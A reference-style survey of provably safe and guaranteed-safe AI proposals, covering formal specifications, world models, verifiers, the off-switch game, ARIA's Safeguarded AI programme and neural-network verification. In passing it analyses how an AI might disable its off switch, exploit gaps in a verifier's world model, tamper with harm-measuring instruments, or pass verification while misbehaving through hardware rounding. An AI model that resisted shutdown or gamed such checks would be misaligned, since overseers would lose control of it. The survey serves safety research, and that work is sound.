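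Tegmark and Omohundro suggest in *Provably safe systems* that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons should impose those requirements and run only versions that provably meet them. These requirements need different kinds of specification. Engineers can express much of "never escapes" as limits on what the system may connect to, but "never lies" depends on what the system believes, and "never invents bioweapons" depends on biology. The paper recommends starting with goals that are easier to specify, such as making it impossible to log in to a computer without valid credentials, before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct".

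### The dispute about DNA machines

The most detailed argument about these ideas was about biology. DNA synthesis machines assemble DNA to order, and Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to stop terrorists from using them to make a virus. They wrote that the machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and that AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans".

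In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that nobody could produce such a proof in the near future. He thought the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to people is to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a cell that researchers had made as simple as possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a whole body for a year would take about a billion billion times as much computation, even if human cells were that simple.

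The simulation would also need a starting state. Researchers at Google had recently mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce over a billion terabytes. Dickson added that a virus is only one of the ways a DNA sequence could do harm, so even this simulation would cover only part of the specification.

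Omohundro replied that he had something much simpler in mind. He accepted that nobody can yet tell in general which sequences are harmless. In his design, a government body or a research committee would decide which ones are acceptable and attach a digital signature to each. The machine would satisfy

*for every sequence x, if the machine makes x, then x has a valid signature.*

A proof of this concerns cryptography and hardware that erases its keys if anyone tampers with it. It doesn't involve biology, because the people who sign the sequences make the biological judgments. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a similar example, a machine that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". Another defender complained that Dickson had attacked a far more ambitious proposal than this.

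The complaint is only partly fair. "Provably safe for humans" is a claim about outcomes, and Dickson read the 2023 paper literally. The narrower proposals concern the machine's outputs, so they belong in the second row of the table, and his argument about simulation does not affect them.

Critics reply that the narrower property is not the safety people wanted. A machine that refuses every pathogen on a list will still make a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, and new viruses are what many experts fear most. One critic, who supports proof-carrying code, gave an example from software. A programmer can prove that a program never overruns its memory. But to specify that the program also never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database with a series of innocent-looking requests, the programmer would have to describe every way it could damage the rest of the world. The critic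 expected the problem to be much harder for DNA, since software engineers can at least copy the database and study it.

Requiring a signature partly addresses this, because the machine refuses any new sequence until the committee approves it. In the terms used for update gates, the lock is sound if the committee never signs a harmful sequence, and it is incomplete because it blocks harmless sequences that the committee has not examined. The proof ensures that nobody can get around the committee, but the committee could still approve a harmful sequence by mistake.

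Some defenders hope to prove more than this. They propose to compare every protein that a virus's DNA encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. This test is an over-approximation, so it would also block some useful gene therapies. It would need a model of tiny patches of cell surface instead of whole bodies. Its proponents admit that the test is beyond present abilities, and it would still leave out harm that doesn't depend on entering human cells, such as crop disease.

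Both sides therefore accept that a lock is feasible and that a general proof of harmlessness is not, at least for now. They disagree about how much the lock would help. It would help a great deal against an AI system that can design a virus but cannot deceive the committee, and much less against one that can do both.

### Advice and persuasion

Some harms, such as deceiving a committee, are particularly hard to specify because they happen through ordinary language. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers the requirement that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person and their circumstances, so E would have to include those facts. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline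 cases.

Developers often replace a vague word such as "harm" with something they can measure. The measure may track harm closely at first but stop doing so once a system optimises for it, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. If a waterworks judges its AI by the number of complaints about wet floors, the AI can do well by keeping the floors dry or by making it harder to complain. A more capable system will find more ways to suppress complaints, so the specification has to become more accurate as the system improves.

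A critic of this research asked its defenders how they would write an over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that an AI will not exploit it. The defenders had said that their methods were meant for AI systems that might be too dangerous to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A model that allows people to react to a message in any way would rule out every useful system, as it did for messages sent over the internet. The specification is no easier to write, because Φ would have to allow a doctor's honest warning and forbid a swindler's lie, though both can work by frightening people.

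The defenders do not claim to solve this. They say their approach does not suit chatbots and works better for tasks such as managing power grids and supply chains. For those tasks, they propose to limit what the AI can communicate by asking only questions with a provably unique correct answer. Suppose engineers ask for the lowest safe switching level of the tank in whole centimetres. The answer is 30, and a checker can confirm that it is the only correct one. The AI can only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information of its own choosing. If the engineers instead ask for a report, and 1,000 different reports would be acceptable, the AI's choice of report can convey about ten bits.

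This again specifies outputs, and it avoids psychology altogether. But a bit from each question adds up over thousands of them, and most of what people ask an AI for has no unique correct answer. The critic wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work the restriction would still allow. Designing a successor would probably not qualify, because many designs could meet any reasonable requirements.

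### From what people mean to what they write

Even a specification that mentions nothing outside the program can fail to match what its author wanted. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". He gives the example of a user who asks an AI to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. A language model will usually write code for the first without asking. A formal specification would show which interpretation the model chose, but only the user can say whether it was right.

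The central bottleneck, in Lahiri's view, is that only the user knows the right answer. He recommends testing a specification against examples before anyone writes the program, to check that it accepts correct results and rejects deliberately altered ones. In one case, GPT-4 had written a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, and expert reviewers had rated it "strong". But an automatic test found that the specification always accepted an empty result, as in the sorting example.

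Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, reports several encouraging results, many of them from his own group:

- On a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions that language models wrote from plain descriptions of the code caught one bug in eight.
- A system called TiCoder finds inputs on which its candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.
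- Another system turned the written standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications, and then into provably correct programs that read those formats.

The user study was small, and Lahiri stresses that most of this evidence comes from benchmark problems. He lists larger programs, changes to existing code and software with side effects among the open problems, and AI agents involve all three. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes agents as programmable systems whose programming model is "implicit, probabilistic, and only partially specified", and proposes that developers write specifications for them and analyse their prompts, plans and tools before deployment.

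TiCoder works because a user who cannot write the specification can still recognise the right answer. Most people can do this for a short list of numbers. With an engineer to explain the options, they could probably do it for many questions about a power grid, but they could not do it for two plans whose consequences differ mainly thirty years from now, or for a new chip design that no human understands. A self-improving system will tend to produce more choices like these as it improves, so this method of closing the intent gap will work less well when people need it most.

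### When the concepts change

A specification can also match its author's intent and later lose its meaning. An agent's ontology is the set of things its model of the world contains, such as pumps, people or atoms. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc pointed out that if an agent's goal is defined in terms of its ontology and the agent adopts a better one, the goal may not be well defined in the new ontology. The agent has to resolve this before it can plan.

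Suppose the tank's controller represents the water by one number, the level, and later builds a better model in which the water has waves and its height varies from point to point. "The level" could now mean the average height, the highest point or the height at the float. The original specification doesn't define which, because its author was thinking of still water. If it means the average, the specification still holds when the average is 95 cm and a wave reaches 103 cm, even though water spills over the rim.

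People have had the same difficulty defining death. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's heart and brain stopped working at nearly the same time, so doctors did not need to choose between them. Then ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped, and doctors and lawyers had to decide what "dead" should mean. A rule that a machine must never cause a death would have needed the same decision.

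In symbols, if Φ applies to states of the old model, the system needs a translation f from each new state to an old one:

*Φ_new(s) = Φ(f(s)).*

Different translations give different specifications, and logic alone cannot show which is right. De Blanc argued that agents need a well-defined procedure for choosing one and tried several approaches on small examples. For a self-improving system, f becomes part of the trusted base. A gate could check a successor's proof that it satisfies Φ_new, but even a valid proof would be worthless if the successor had chosen a translation under which its plans happen to be acceptable.

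Specifications of outputs are much less vulnerable. The rule "The valve never releases more than 10 litres at a time" refers to a valve that people built and can measure, so the system can revise its theory of chemistry without changing what the rule requires. Specifications about harm and human welfare are the hardest to write and the most likely to need translating.

### Letting the system learn the objective

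Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes that designers stop trying to write the objective down. In his approach, the system aims to satisfy people's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what those are and learns about them from people's behavior. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the main formal version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a game between a human and an AI system. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it, so the AI has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. A natural specification is then that the AI is "provably beneficial" to the human.

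The best-known result concerns whether such a system would let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell co-wrote, a robot R is considering an action that is worth U to a human H, but R does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let H decide. If H always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the advantage of waiting is

*Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),*

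where E[·] here means the average over what R thinks U might be. This is never negative, so R never loses by waiting. Suppose R thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because H stops the action whenever it is bad.

Real people make mistakes, so if π(U) is the probability that H allows an action worth U, waiting is worth E[π(U)·U]. In the example, if H makes the right decision 80% of the time, waiting is worth 4, and R still prefers it. At 60%, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and below that R does better by disabling the switch. If R were 95% sure that the action was good, H would have to be right more than 95% of the time for waiting to be better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches the same general conclusion that a robot has less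 incentive to let itself be switched off when it is very certain what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational.

The result therefore assumes that people act at least roughly in line with a utility function, a single measure of how much they want each outcome. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues instead that human values come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times for different situations, and that no utility function can combine them. If so, the robot is trying to learn a utility function that does not exist, though one might still describe people well enough in a narrow setting such as a waterworks.

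The robot also has to know how people's actions relate to what they want. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data do not uniquely identify a person's objective, and that many learning methods are very sensitive to their assumptions about human behaviour. For example, an operator may switch the pump off every evening because they want a high water level, misread the gauge, or dislike the noise, and the action looks the same in each case.

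Russell's approach replaces a specification of what is safe with a claim about human behaviour, which belongs in the environment model. That may be a good exchange, because people can study behaviour, whereas no experiment shows whether a specification is the right one. But the system could influence the behaviour it learns from, which again raises the question about exploiting human psychology. And if its model of people is wrong, more data can make it confident in false conclusions. For example, a system that assumes operators care only about the water will eventually become confident that the evening operator wants a high level. By then it will have lost most of the uncertainty that gave it a reason to wait for that operator's decision.

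## Guarantees relative to a stated world model

A proof can be useful even if its environment model is incomplete and its specification is narrow. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems around such proofs. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Russell, defined it in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

The framework has three components: a world model (the environment model E), a safety specification (Φ), and a verifier. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the AI system satisfies Φ in E and produces a certificate, which is evidence that other people can check. The AI's outputs reach the world only if the verifier approves them.

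In the formal definition, a policy π is a rule that chooses an action for every possible history of actions and observations. A world model m gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what may happen next, so it can represent Knightian uncertainty. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a failure, and the verifier V calculates or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if

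*V(π, m) lies within a permitted range,*

for example, at most one in a million. Ideally, the public would decide the range by collective deliberation, as it might for a nuclear plant.

The paper ranks ways to build each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Some of the levels are:

| Component | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: none, so the training data contains the assumptions implicitly | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
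| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: a pool of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

The ranking does not indicate which levels are feasible, and nobody knows how to write a Level 7 specification. A system can mix levels, with a very strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. According to the paper, strong guarantees will probably need a verifier at Level 8 or above.

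### One plan for an electricity grid

Balancing an electricity grid is a favourite example among supporters of the framework. Supply has to match demand at every moment, or equipment starts to disconnect and customers lose power. Suppose an AI planner runs the grid of a small island, with these invented figures as the environment model E for the next half-hour:

- Customers use between 90 and 110 megawatts (MW), and wind turbines supply between 20 and 40 MW.
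- A battery can supply or absorb up to 25 MW. It holds 20 megawatt-hours (MWh) and has room for 40.
- A gas plant has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking down. If it does, an emergency cable from the mainland takes over at once and carries up to 100 MW.
- The cable also has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, independently of the gas plant.

Φ requires that the chance of a blackout in the half-hour be at most 1 in 20 million. There are 17,520 half-hours in a year, so this keeps the yearly chance below one in a thousand. A plan then goes through these steps:

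1. The planner proposes running the gas plant at 70 MW and letting the battery make up the difference. The planner can be any kind of AI system, and nobody needs to understand how it chose 70.
2. The verifier works out the extremes. Demand minus wind is at least 90 − 40 = 50 MW and at most 110 − 20 = 90 MW. The battery therefore has to absorb or supply at most 20 MW, which is within its limit. Its charge changes by at most 10 MWh, so it stays between 10 and 30.
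3. If the gas plant breaks down, the cable can carry the full 90 MW. A blackout therefore requires both to fail, which has a chance of at most 1 in 100 million.
4. The verifier writes out this reasoning as a formal proof. A small proof checker confirms it, and the command goes to the gas plant.
5. During the half-hour, a monitor compares demand, wind and the battery's charge with E. If a reading falls outside E, a simpler backup controller takes over.
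6. Before the half-hour ends, the planner needs a certificate for its next plan. Without one, the backup controller takes over.

If the planner instead proposes 60 MW to save fuel, the verifier rejects the plan and returns a counterexample in which demand is 110 MW, wind supplies 20 MW, and the battery would have to supply the remaining 30 MW.

A plan can be safe for half an hour and still leave the grid in a bad position, for instance with an almost empty battery. Supporters of the framework therefore suggest also requiring every plan to leave the grid in a state from which the backup controller could keep it safe. The verifier then needs to check the clever planner's behaviour only a short way ahead. The proof about the backup controller must cover a longer period, but engineers can keep that controller simple.

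### The claim that proof is the only path

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro had made the stronger claim, in *Provably safe systems*, that proof is the only path to AGI that people can control. In their plan, AI systems write proof-carrying code, while people write the specification and keep control of the proof checker. Worldwide standards would require makers of powerful chips to ensure that their hardware runs only programs with valid proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to extract what neural networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify, so the finished programs would mostly not be neural networks.

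Their argument for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. The theorem guarantees that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation those axioms allow. They argue that, since computers have a finite number of states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a powerful enough AGI may find a way to do it.

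The theorem shows only that if a property has no proof, the axioms allow some situation that violates it, and that situation may be impossible in reality. Suppose the model of a water tank's environment allows an inflow of 60 litres a minute, but the real pipe can deliver at most 30. No proof of safety exists in that model, yet no adversary can make the tank overflow by sending more water. A missing proof implies a real weakness only if the axioms describe the system and its surroundings exactly. Even then, a proof might exist but be too long for anyone to find. The argument is better as practical advice that people who face a clever adversary should hesitate to rely on a property that nobody has proved.

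The two proposals have a lot in common, and both allow for probability. Tegmark and Omohundro call for research into proofs that the probabilities of undesirable outcomes are below specified limits. The certificate for the island's grid would be such a proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro differ from Dalrymple and colleagues over what evidence is good enough. Tegmark and Omohundro consider only proof absolutely trustworthy, so a bound on a probability would itself need a proof. The definition used by Dalrymple and colleagues also allows an estimate that approaches the right answer with more computing time, even if nobody can prove how close it is today. Dalrymple and colleagues regard their framework as one part of a portfolio of safety research and accept that there may be other routes to a quantitative guarantee.

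They also treat doubt about the model differently. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the limits that verified hardware would impose to laws of physics, and leave the errors in modelling that hardware as a research problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes the doubt in the final figure. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps justifies a confidence of

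*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

that the real system will meet its specification. Suppose that in one half-hour in a million, a storm breaks both the island's gas plant and its cable, which E treats as independent. Over a year, the confidence is 0.999999 to the power 17,520, or about 98.3%. The remaining 1.7% is about 17 times the chance of a blackout that Φ was meant to allow. The proof cannot supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from weather records or judgment.

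### Bounding harm across many theories

A verifier can also account for doubt about the model by reasoning with many models at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee. Each member has a different theory of the world, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the correct one may lose. If they always adopt the most pessimistic forecast, they can never underestimate the danger. In a large committee, though, some member will predict disaster whatever the action, so the committee has to ignore members whose theories have become too implausible.

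To decide which theories to ignore, the method lists them from most to least probable, given the data so far. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose, and a smaller α keeps more theories. Let δ be the chance of error that the designers will accept, and let P\* be the probability that the true theory had before any data arrived. The theorem says that if α is less than δ · P\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

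*true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory kept,*

for every action and at all times.

The proof uses the fact that data produced by the true theory seldom lower that theory's probability by much. On average, 1 divided by the true theory's current probability does not rise. The chance that this reciprocal ever grows twentyfold is therefore at most one in twenty, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a one in twenty chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability always stays at or above δ · P\*. When it does, the method always keeps the true theory, because δ · P\* is more than α and the combined probability in the test is never more than 1.

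Suppose the island's verifier has three theories about breakdowns:

| Theory | Probability now | Chance of a blackout under the 70 MW plan |
|---|---|---|
| The gas plant and cable fail independently | 70% | 1 in 100 million |
| A storm can break both | 25% | 1 in a million |
| A shared software fault can stop both | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |

With α at 0.3, the verifier keeps only the first theory and approves the plan. With α at 0.1, it also keeps the second, which raises the bound to 1 in a million. That is above the limit of 1 in 20 million, so the verifier rejects the plan. If the storm theory is true and started at 20%, designers who want 95% confidence need α below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the verifier then keeps all three theories. But they do not know which theory is true, so they do not know P\*. In effect, they have to choose the lowest starting probability for the true theory at which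 the guarantee should still hold.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list and starts with a probability above zero. This is the realizability condition, which an AI system in the real world is unlikely to meet exactly. Bengio and colleagues hope that later versions can work with partial theories. The method also assumes that a computer can calculate the probabilities well, and it needs some data about which outcomes are harmful. A simpler version relies on a single cautious theory, but it requires independent observations from a source that never changes. It also holds only once there is enough data, and the theorem does not give the amount needed.

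A small experiment shows how much caution these guarantees can require. An agent chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the most rewarding machines were often the most dangerous. The agent had 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about what determined the payouts, and a guardrail blocked any machine whose estimated chance of exploding was too high.

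The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little, and it blocked so little when α was close to 1 that the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the hypotheses, and sometimes did worse on both deaths and reward. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, so the theorem gives 95% confidence only when α is below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of machines that had a 50% chance of exploding.

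The method could, however, block an AI's first attempt to tamper with the instrument that records harm. Until the AI tampers with it, the theories "this action causes harm" and "this action causes the instrument to record harm" predict the same data, so no amount of that data can separate them. If α is small enough, the method will probably keep both theories. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can then block the attempt. In practice, though, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the AI proposing the actions has not learned to exploit the network's mistakes.

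### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In his conference talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that the framework hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Its supporters still have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would.

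Supporters answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, even when nobody writes them down. A company that releases a model after testing it assumes that users will behave roughly as the testers did. The framework makes such assumptions explicit, so outsiders can dispute them and a monitor can check some of them while the system runs.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework paper, now directs the largest attempt to put it into practice, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). She accepts in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that as AI does more of the proving, the specifications and assumptions become the main things people have to trust. The programme therefore plans tools that help people audit both, for instance by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also plans run-time monitors that check whether new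 observations fit the environment model.

Turning the question of whether an AI is safe into claims about its environment can be progress if those claims are easier to check. For the island's AI planner, there are only a few claims, about demand, wind, a battery and two breakdown rates, and engineers have records on all of these. Threat modelling would also help, because someone listing what could go wrong may well think of the storm, which the proof would never reveal. For an AI that talks to people, the equivalent claims would be about human psychology, and writing them down does not make them easier to check.

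Run-time monitoring still seems useful when a guarantee is conditional, because a monitor can alert people when the condition fails. One critic objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But a monitor can only help if the failure gives some warning. If the island's wind output falls to 19 MW, below the range in E, the battery still has at least 4 MW to spare and the backup controller has time to act. If a storm breaks the gas plant and the cable in the same second, the blackout will already have started when the monitor detects the problem.

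*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also answers the objection that the world is too complex to model. It argues that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, good enough world models must be possible. This is plausible, but it does not show that *people* could write or audit such a model, since an AI's own model might be in a form that nobody else can read.

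Hatfield-Dodds also argued that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to analyze. Supporters largely agree but reply that the verifier checks the planner's outputs, not its weights. His argument about competition is harder to answer. He expects explicit, verified software to lose to machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so he thinks somebody will still build general systems and face the risks.

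Critics also complain that supporters discuss closed domains such as power grids when asked whether the approach is feasible, but advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. This complaint is largely fair. Supporters reply that many narrow applications could together provide a lot of safety, especially if they protect power, water and communications from attack. That would make the world more resilient to a dangerous AI without making the AI itself safe. One critic called the whole approach vaporware and asked for a demonstration.

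### ARIA's attempt to build it

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was supposed to give AI the sort of quantitative guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. When the programme launched, ARIA (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular application, such as balancing a grid. By the end of the programme, ARIA wanted to show that such a system could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), success would produce a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees was a viable path.

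The programme had three parts: a language and platform for models and proofs, a machine-learning effort to build the AI that would use them, and applications. ARIA set aside £18 million for the machine-learning part and planned to give it to a single non-profit organisation, but cancelled this part in November 2025, close to the application deadline. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop, and that he would probably have selected no team.

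The May 2026 thesis gives the same reason and adds that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. Ammann therefore shifted the programme's aim towards making society more resilient, and the £18 million went to the tools.

The most ambitious of these is a common modelling language. Engineers describe different systems in different formal languages, such as differential equations for a generator and a list of states and transitions for its control software. A proof about a whole power grid needs both in one model. The programme's goal is a single foundation for expressing and combining these languages, with room for both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. This foundation would also let specifications limit the chance of harm relative to doing nothing. A related project is a database, for use by large numbers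 of AI agents, that can refuse any new entry without a valid proof.

For systems that contain neural networks, the programme's plan is to use certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If an engineer can show that this quantity always falls until the system reaches its resting state, the system must settle there, and the engineer can prove this without calculating its path. AI can find such a function, and a small checker can confirm it.

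The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections now used by power grids and water systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in total funding and is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack what they build. Grids remain a possible application, and PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* project aims to develop safeguarded AI agents to coordinate flexible electricity use. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

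We can learn little from these changes about whether the original plan would have worked, because ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part before anybody had built a gatekeeper. If Dalrymple is right about commercial models, one obstacle has become smaller, because proofs will be easier to find. But in software, the environment model is relatively small, and DARPA's HACMS programme had already had success there with proofs that people wrote. A verified firewall would be valuable and would show that AI can speed up such work, but it would not answer the critics, who doubt that anyone can write an adequate model of a national grid, let alone of the people who use it. The second reason for the change is political, but it affects safety just as much, because a gatekeeper offers no protection from AI systems whose owners choose not to use one.

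### Systems that change themselves

The formal definition of a guaranteed safe system contains a single policy π. A policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, so it can describe some systems that change, such as a tank controller that adjusts its own switching level. But the verifier can evaluate π directly only if somebody can describe π, including every change the system might make to itself. Nobody can do that for a system whose later versions will use ideas that no one has had yet.

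The framework avoids this difficulty when the verifier checks each output instead of the system. The island's planner could rewrite itself every night, and the verifier would check the next morning's plan as usual. This is the same design as the fixed checker that avoids the Löbian obstacle, and it also requires that the planner cannot affect the checker or the power plant except by submitting plans.

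Self-improvement can still weaken such a guarantee, as it did for the Gödel machine that cut its pump's output and lost the spare capacity that had made a false axiom harmless. Suppose E gives the battery's maximum output as 25 MW, but on cold days it can supply only 21 MW. The error is harmless while the plan runs the gas plant at 70 MW, because the battery never has to supply more than 20 MW. An improved planner then finds that running the plant at 65 MW would save fuel. The battery may now have to supply 25 MW, which E allows, so the verifier approves the plan, and the power fails on the first cold day with high demand and little wind. A planner that looks for the cheapest plan it can get approved will tend to find the places where E is more favorable than reality, and a more capable planner will find more of them.

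The AI might also output a successor. The definition requires E to include all future effects relevant to Φ, which for a successor means the effects of everything it does. This is manageable if the successor is another planner behind the same gate. If it has new tools, or is meant to replace the gate, E has to cover actions that nobody can list in advance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each version is then a fixed system with its own certificate, provided verification can keep pace with the changes.

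The gate will also need changes. If the island builds a second wind farm, E will be out of date and somebody will have to revise it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable meta-contracts", formal rules about how people may change the other rules, for instance by a particular voting procedure. These can guarantee that a revision followed the procedure, but not that the new model is accurate. ARIA intends AI agents to help write the models and extend the tools, so the people who audit E will be checking a document partly written by the kind of system it is supposed to constrain.

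## Weaker guarantees for systems that learn and change

Engineers can certify a system relative to a world model only if someone can write that model. Nobody can do this for most learning systems, but engineers can still prove properties of a single trained network, put a verified monitor between a network and the machinery it controls, or limit how often the check that approves updates makes mistakes.

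### Passing bounds through a network

People cannot read a neural network's weights, but the network is still a formula that multiplies and adds numbers in layers. Between layers, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A verification tool can take a range of inputs and work out which outputs the network could give.

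Take a network with one input x, two neurons a and b, and one output y:

- a = ReLU(x + 1)
- b = ReLU(x − 1)
- y = a − b

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2, and the specification requires y to be at most 2.5. The simplest method passes a range from each layer to the next. Since x + 1 lies between 1 and 3, so does a. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, b lies between 0 and 1. The largest possible output then appears to be 3 − 0 = 3, so the proof fails.

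The specification does hold. The method failed because it ignored the fact that a and b depend on the same x. When a is 3, x is 2 and b must be 1. Better tools keep track of this by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. Here a is exactly x + 1. ReLU never returns less than its input, so b is at least x − 1, and for x between 0 and 2 it is at most x/2. Therefore

*y ≤ (x + 1) − (x − 1) = 2, and y ≥ (x + 1) − x/2 ≥ 1.*

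In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions grow from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to prove anything. The tool then picks a neuron whose output might or might not be zero and treats the two cases separately, because the neuron's function is exactly a straight line in each. Repeating this always settles the question eventually, but n undecided neurons can produce 2^n cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network, though good tools succeed by finding proofs that need few splits.

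### What the tools can prove

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for every situation and stored it in a table of about 2 gigabytes. They trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and advises either "clear of conflict" or one of four turns. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They also found that another desired property did not hold. Engineers can now do such proofs with commercial software, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates this on the same networks.

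An annual competition compares the tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The teams had to fix their tools' settings before they saw the final tests. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of comparison, with the organisers running every tool on standard hardware to measure its speed and how well it scales. Benchmarks have ranged from ACAS Xu to an image classifier with about 138 million weights, for which the tools only had to consider changes to a few pixels. The largest open language models have around a trillion weights, thousands of times as many.

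Besides size, another obstacle is that most benchmarks for image classifiers test only robustness near one input, meaning whether the network gives the same label when every colour value in a particular picture changes by at most some small amount. This is far from proving safe behaviour. The camera image from the start of this reference has 1.8 million colour values of 256 shades each. If every value can move up or down by at most two shades, the proof covers 5 to the power 1,800,000 images, which is only about one in 10 to the power 3 million of all possible images. It doesn't cover an image of the same pedestrian one step to the left. The proof also assumes that the original label was right, so a network can be provably robust while labelling a pedestrian as a shadow. For text there is not even a natural way to define "near", because adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses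 an instruction.

The ACAS Xu properties are better because they cover whole regions of input and describe behavior a pilot would want. But each property concerns one piece of advice at a time. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advice and on how both aircraft move in between, so proving that they won't collide also requires a model of the environment. The tools also usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, though real hardware rounds its results. Researchers have exploited this rounding to build networks that misbehave after a tool has approved them.

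A system that retrains itself needs a new proof for its new weights. That may be practical for a network the size of ACAS Xu's, and the verification tool could then be used to block updates that fail verification.

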